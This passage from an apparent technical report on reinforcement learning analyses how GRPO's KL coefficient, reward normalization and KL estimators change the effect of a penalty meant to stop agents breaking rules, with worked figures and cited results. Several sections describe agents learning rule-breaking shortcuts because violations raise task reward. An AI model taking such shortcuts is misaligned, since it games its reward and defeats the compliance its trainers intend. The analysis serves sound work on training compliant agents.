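The four positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Wu and Tang's claim about order is untested, and PRISM changes the model rather than the normalization. GDPO and CorrGRPO do disagree, over whether the weight of a violation relative to success should adapt to how often each occurs. Separate normalization suits a trainer who wants a rare violation to have a strong effect and trusts the detector. A trainer who has worked out how large the penalty should be in units of task reward needs to add the penalty to the task reward before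 normalizing.

### When a larger multiplier makes violations more common

Raising the multiplier on a violation penalty does not always reduce violations. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) trained a hybrid-vehicle controller that had to finish a run of 3,605 steps with the battery within a narrow band of its target charge. Towards the end of training, the controller met this constraint in 39.8 percent of rollouts with the multiplier at 100, 79.7 percent at 350, and only 49.2 percent at 1,000.

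Rownak and colleagues attribute the decline to noisier gradients from the large penalty at the final step. The sweep used a single seed, but the drop is larger than the spread across four seeds at the best setting, where results ranged from 66.9 to 84.0 percent. The controller is a small network, not a language model, so the best multiplier gives no information about λ for a coding agent.

The method also subtracts a second penalty from the advantage after normalization. Raising the cap on that penalty above 0.1 made results steadily worse, so applying it after normalization did not make it safe to increase. To keep advantages from exploding when the rollouts become nearly identical, the method sets a minimum standard deviation that grows with the average size of the returns.

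## How the scale of the KL penalty changes the weight of a violation penalty

The KL penalty, which grows as the agent moves away from the reference model, also affects how much λ reduces violations. If the reference model often breaks the rule, the KL penalty works against the violation penalty by pulling the agent back towards violations. How far violations fall depends on the ratio of λ to β, the KL penalty's coefficient.

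### The optimum without normalization

Suppose that the trainer leaves the rewards as they are and maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right]$$

The log-ratio is positive for a trajectory that has become more likely than it was under the reference model. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, give a short proof of the standard result that the best policy is

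$$\pi^*(\tau)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

A violation lowers the reward by λ, so it multiplies a trajectory's weight by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. If violating and clean trajectories succeed equally often under the reference model, the ratio of violating to clean trajectories shrinks by the same factor.

If a reference model breaks the rule in 30 percent of runs, the odds of a violation are 0.43. With λ = β = 0.5, those odds are multiplied by $e^{-1}$ ≈ 0.37 and fall to 0.16, a violation rate of about 14 percent. With β = 0.04 and the same λ, the factor is $e^{-12.5}$, and about two runs in a million contain a violation.

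With the larger β, the trained policy still commits violations because eliminating them all would add more in KL penalty than it would remove in violation penalties. A policy that copies the reference model but never commits a violation has a KL divergence of −log 0.7 = 0.36 from it. At β = 0.5, the resulting KL penalty is 0.18, while the policy avoids only 0.15 in violation penalties (a violation rate of 0.3 times a penalty of 0.5). At β = 0.04, the KL penalty is 0.014, well below 0.15.

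If violations help the agent succeed, the odds also change by a second factor:

$$\frac{\text{odds}^*}{\text{odds}_{\text{ref}}}=e^{-\lambda/\beta}\cdot\frac{1-c_v+c_v\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-c_c+c_c\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

Here $c_v$ and $c_c$ are the success rates of violating and clean trajectories under the reference model. In the running example they are 2/3 and 2/5, and the reference model's violation rate is 37.5 percent. With β = 0.5 and no penalty, the violation rate rises to 47 percent. A penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 25 percent.

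A small β makes the optimal policy follow the total reward more closely, whether or not that reward favors compliance. A violating success scores 1 − λ and a clean failure scores 0, so if clean attempts never succeed, nearly every run at the optimum breaks the rule when β = 0.04 and λ = 0.5. Preventing this takes a penalty of about 1 or more. If clean successes exist but are 1,000 times rarer than violating ones under the reference model, the two become equally likely at the optimum when λ = β log 1,000, which is 0.28 for β = 0.04.

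These figures describe where training would end if it converged, while the break-even penalty of 0.8 in the running example describes the direction of a single update. The two can disagree. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.04, the first update reinforces violating successes, even though the optimal policy produces almost none. Training then reaches that optimum only if the agent learns clean solutions in time.

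### Dividing by the standard deviation turns β into βσ

GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation σ but doesn't divide the KL penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that, for very large groups, this is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and replacing β with βσ. In the running example with λ = 0.5, σ is 0.496, so a β of 0.04 has the same effect as a β of about 0.02 with the original rewards.

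The effective KL coefficient, βσ, falls as the agent becomes more consistent. If the agent's success rate rises from 50 to 95 percent and no rollout breaks the rule, σ drops from 0.5 to 0.22 and βσ drops from 0.02 to 0.009. The KL penalty therefore constrains the agent least on tasks it has almost mastered. This helps if the reference model tends to commit the violation, but it also lets a minor style reward or a detector's false alarms move the agent further from the reference model.

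When all rollouts in a group have the same task outcome, σ is proportional to λ, so λ cancels here too. With one violation among eight rollouts, the ratio λ/(βσ) is about 3/β. Choosing a small λ therefore doesn't make the reference model dominate in these groups.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, calculate how far the optimal policy lies from the starting model. With raw rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of $p$, the KL divergence is approximately $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$. With normalized rewards it is $1/(2\beta^2)$, whatever the success rate. The same reasoning applies to a group whose rollouts differ only in whether they violate. With a penalty of $\lambda$ and a violation rate of $q$, the raw-reward divergence is $\lambda^2q(1-q)/(2\beta^2)$. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and one rollout in eight violates, this is about 900 times smaller than the normalized divergence.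 The approximation requires $\beta$ to be large compared with the rewards, so at $\beta = 0.04$ it shows the pattern but not the actual distances.

### GRPO's KL term has a different optimum

The exponential formula also assumes that the update follows the true gradient of the KL divergence. GRPO's usual KL term doesn't. For each sampled token, it computes

$$D=u-\log u-1,\qquad u=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

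and differentiates this directly as part of the loss. Vojnovic and Yun show that training then settles where every output $o$ that the model still produces satisfies

$$\pi(o)\left(1-\frac{\bar A(o)}{\beta}\right)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)$$

with $\bar A(o)$ as the output's expected advantage. The probability of a penalized output falls in proportion to $1/(1+|\bar A|/\beta)$, which is much slower than exponentially.

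The table applies this condition to the 30 percent reference model and shows the violation rate at the optimum, assuming a single choice between a violating and a clean trajectory with the same task outcome.

| Method | λ | β = 0.5 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential formula | 0.5 | 14% | 0.0002% |
| Exponential formula | 0.01 | 30% | 25% |
| GRPO, groups of two | any | 11% | 1.2% |
| GRPO, groups of eight | any | 5% | 0.5% |
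| GRPO without the standard deviation, groups of eight | 0.5 | 17% | 2.6% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation, groups of eight | 0.01 | 30% | 26% |

With β = 0.04 and groups of eight, the KL term keeps GRPO from reducing violations below one run in 200, even if λ is raised. Suppose training has reduced the violation rate to 0.3 percent, a hundredth of the reference model's rate. When the model does sample the violation, $u$ is 100, and the KL term pushes its probability up with a strength of 0.04 × 99 ≈ 4. The violation's advantage in a group of eight can't fall below −2.65, however large λ is, so its probability rises again. The true KL gradient would push it up with a strength of only about 0.04 × log 100 ≈ 0.18.

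Larger groups reduce the remaining violations because an answer that is the only violation in its group gets a more negative advantage when the group is larger. For very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun prove that the better of two answers has a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$ at the optimum, or 99.8 percent at β = 0.04. This bound holds as long as the reference model gives that answer with nonzero probability. In practice, training also has to sample the compliant behavior, and no value of β guarantees that.

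### Removing the standard deviation but keeping β

Dr. GRPO's unscaled advantages make λ matter again, as the last two rows of the table show. They also strengthen the KL penalty relative to the reward, because its coefficient goes back from βσ to β. The reference model's pull doubles in a group with σ = 0.5 and becomes 4.6 times as strong in a group with a 95 percent success rate. If all rollouts fail and one incurs a penalty of 0.1, σ is only 0.033, so the pull becomes about 30 times as strong.

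A trainer who removes the standard deviation and wants similar restraint on typical tasks should therefore also lower β, for example from 0.04 to 0.02 if σ is usually around 0.5. No single β can reproduce the old balance in every group, because σ varies. Group size also has a small effect, since subtracting a mean that includes the rollout multiplies its expected advantage by 1 − 1/G, or 0.875 for eight rollouts.

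Dividing by a fixed constant $c$, as Tang and colleagues did for their driving planner, makes the effective KL coefficient β$c$ in every group. The choice of $c$ sets both the size of the update and how strongly the KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model.

### Which estimator, and where it goes

Computing the exact KL divergence over whole trajectories is impossible in practice, so software estimates it from sampled tokens. Two common estimators are K1, the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and K3, the formula for $D$ above. Both give the right value on average, but only K1 can be negative for a single token.

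The trainer can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, treating it as a fixed number like any other penalty, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared both placements for each of two estimators in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, sampling each batch from the current model, with a KL coefficient β between 0.05 and 1.

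| Estimator and placement | Gradient of the KL divergence | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | unbiased | stable |
| K1 in the loss | biased, zero on average | unstable at some settings |
| K3 in the reward | biased | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss (usual in GRPO) | biased | stable |

K1 in the loss adds noise but doesn't hold the model near the reference, because its average gradient is zero. A reference model that follows the rule then offers no protection against violations, whatever the value of β.

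K3 in the loss works better than its bias suggests because it has the same gradient as another sensible quantity, the per-token KL divergence with the two models swapped. K1 in the reward still gave better final models. At β = 0.05, its average relative improvement over K3 in the loss was 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on physics, chemistry and biology questions for Qwen, and 16 and 4 percent for Llama. Using either estimator in both the reward and the loss also gave an unbiased gradient, and it outperformed K3 in the loss in a further test with Qwen.

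Yao and colleagues got the opposite result for the KL penalty in the reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics. All three collapsed when they added the KL penalty to the reward before normalization, but not when they added it to the loss or left it out.

Their explanation starts from what GRPO optimizes when it normalizes only the task reward. For rewards of 0 and 1, this is a nonlinear function of the success rate $p$, namely $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, with the KL penalty separate and unscaled. Moving the KL penalty into the reward multiplies its gradient by roughly $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The factor is 2 at a success rate of 50 percent and 10 at 99 percent. The KL penalty also changes the standard deviation that divides it. If $K$ is the trajectory's total log-ratio, the variance of the reward becomes

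$$p(1-p)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,K)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(K)$$

Yao and colleagues call this a misweighting, but it has the advantage of keeping the ratio of the violation penalty's λ to β as the trainer set it, since the same standard deviation divides both. The drawback is that β cancels in groups where all rollouts succeed without a violation, because only the KL penalty differs between them. The coefficient of the prediction reward cancelled in the same way in Wang's experiments.

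This may be why the two papers disagree. Shah and colleagues used algorithms that subtract a baseline but don't divide by a standard deviation, so the cancellation couldn't occur. Neither paper tests this explanation directly, and their models and training data also differ. Until someone tests it, a trainer who puts the KL penalty in the reward has good reason not to divide by the standard deviation.

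Yao and colleagues' own method keeps GRPO's normalized advantage and subtracts the KL penalty afterwards. Each token is charged for its own log-ratio and all later ones:

$$A_{i,t}=A_i-\beta\sum_{j\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,j})}$$

The sum is a reward-to-go for the KL penalty. An early token affects which tokens come later and so contributes to their drift, which the ordinary loss term ignores. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the method solved 96 percent of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark within 16 attempts, compared with 90 percent with the KL term in the loss and 92 percent with no KL term. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it did slightly better than the loss term on MATH500 but clearly worse on two sets of competition problems. Because the method normalizes the reward but not the KL penalty, the effective coefficient is again βσ.

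### A sum over 10,000 tokens against one deduction

Agents generate long trajectories, so a KL penalty summed over all their tokens can be much larger than a violation penalty. For example, if a rollout contains 10,000 generated tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.01, the log-ratios sum to 100. With β = 0.04, the KL penalty is 4, which is eight times a violation penalty of 0.5 and four times a task-completion reward of 1.

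Subtracting the group mean removes the part of this charge that all rollouts share, but differences due to length remain. If a clean rollout takes 12,000 tokens and a violating one takes 8,000, their KL charges are 4.8 and 3.2. The violating rollout scores 1.1 higher even after the 0.5 violation penalty. A summed KL penalty could therefore favor a shortcut that breaks the rule and saves tool calls.

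The GRPO loss averages the KL term over tokens instead, which makes the KL penalty in this example 0.0004. But it also averages the advantage term, so the averaging doesn't change the balance between them at any given token. The balance changes because each token's KL term depends only on that token's drift from the reference model. In the running example, λ = 0.5 lowers a violating success's advantage by 0.62. For a token that has become twice as likely as under the reference model, K3 in the loss pushes back with a strength of 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, about a thirtieth of the violation penalty's effect. If the trainer sums the log-ratios instead, the first token of the 10,000-token rollout gets a KL penalty of 4, more than six times the violation penalty's effect.

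The same value of β can therefore be negligible or overwhelming relative to the same λ. Before copying β from another recipe, a trainer should check whether the software sums or averages the KL estimate, and log the estimate's size alongside the deductions.

### When the reference model helps compliance

The KL penalty protects against violations that the reference model rarely commits, but only if β is fairly large. Suppose the reference model breaks the rule in 1 percent of runs, a violation always completes the task, and clean attempts never do. With no violation penalty, the exponential formula gives a violation rate of 7 percent at β = 0.5 and nearly 100 percent at β = 0.04. A β large enough to limit violations also slows the learning of new legitimate behavior, because the KL penalty applies to any departure from the reference model.

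If the reference model often breaks the rule, the KL penalty works against λ. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes this in a simplified model where the agent chooses among good and bad options. The KL penalty moves the log-odds of a bad choice back towards the reference model's value at a rate of β times the remaining gap. If a penalty pushes the log-odds down at a steady rate λ, they settle at λ/β below the reference value, which agrees with the exponential formula.

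The KL term's pull toward the reference model matters most when a trainer phases out the penalty, as Li and Shi do once their agent follows the rules. If the reference model is a copy from before the agent learned the rules, the KL term gradually restores the agent's earlier behavior. The trainer can avoid this by making the reference copy after training on the compliance demonstrations, or by dropping the KL term along with the penalty.

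Replacing the reference model with the current one from time to time lets reductions in the violation rate accumulate. With λ = β = 0.5 and equal success rates, a violation rate of 30 percent would fall to 14, then 5.5, then 2.1 percent, if training converged between replacements. If violations raise the total reward, increases in the violation rate accumulate instead.

Reinforcement learning can reduce violations even when the KL penalty discourages departures from a reference model that commits them. Tang and colleagues started with a driving planner that had learned from human drivers, and more than 10 percent of the scenes in its training data contained speeding. They used this model as the reference and kept the KL penalty. Reinforcement learning still raised the planner's speed-compliance score from 96.6 to 99.5, so the reward outweighed the KL penalty.

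### Current settings, including β = 0

*expo* (2026), which proposes an adaptive β, describes the usual GRPO recipe as having a fixed β and the K3 estimator in the loss. In early 2025, Vojnovic and Yun gave the default β in Hugging Face's widely used TRL library as 0.04 and concluded that the reward would largely determine the outcome at that value. According to Shah and colleagues, veRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL can place K1 in the reward. Another library, Prime-RL, appears to have removed its KL loss term.

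Many recipes now set β to zero. DAPO's developers, for example, left out the KL penalty to let the model explore further and to save the memory that a reference model needs. The evidence on task performance depends on the setting:

- Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *GuirlVG*, trained a model to locate buttons and other elements in screenshots. It scored 83.4 percent with β = 0.04, 84.7 percent with no KL penalty, and 85.6 percent with β = 0.0001.
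- In Shah and colleagues' test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a KL penalty worked best. But when the rollouts came from versions of the model several updates old, training was unstable without one, and a β of just 0.005 stabilized it.
- Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, trained small models to reproduce sequences, with a reward only for a perfect result. On sequences of seven tokens, GRPO's error rate was 14.5 percent with the KL penalty and 66.6 percent without it. At length eight, the figures were 27.6 and 92.5 percent.

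Kaddour's GRPO runs took several passes over each batch of rollouts, so they too trained partly on outdated data. A small KL penalty seems most useful when some of the data is outdated. This is often the case in agent training, because long rollouts finish at different times and waiting for the slowest wastes computation.

With β = 0, the reference model matters only as the starting point, and λ is weighed only against the task reward. At the optimum, any positive penalty is enough to eliminate violations on tasks that the agent can solve within the rules, but λ has to exceed 1 on tasks that it can solve only by breaking them. Without a KL penalty, the agent may also lose good behavior that it had at the start but that the reward doesn't measure, such as following rules that the trainer forgot to include in the violation penalty.

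Changing β during training also changes the effect of λ. If an adaptive scheme lowers β from 0.04 to 0.01, the ratio λ/β quadruples even though λ stays the same. Kang and colleagues instead multiply β by each response's share of the maximum reward, which raised their model's score from 85.6 to 87.4 percent. Their rewards were all zero or positive. With a violation penalty of 0.5, a failed rollout that breaks the rule would score −0.5, which would make the multiplier negative and turn the KL penalty into a bonus for moving away from the reference model. Setting the multiplier to zero whenever the score is negative would prevent this.
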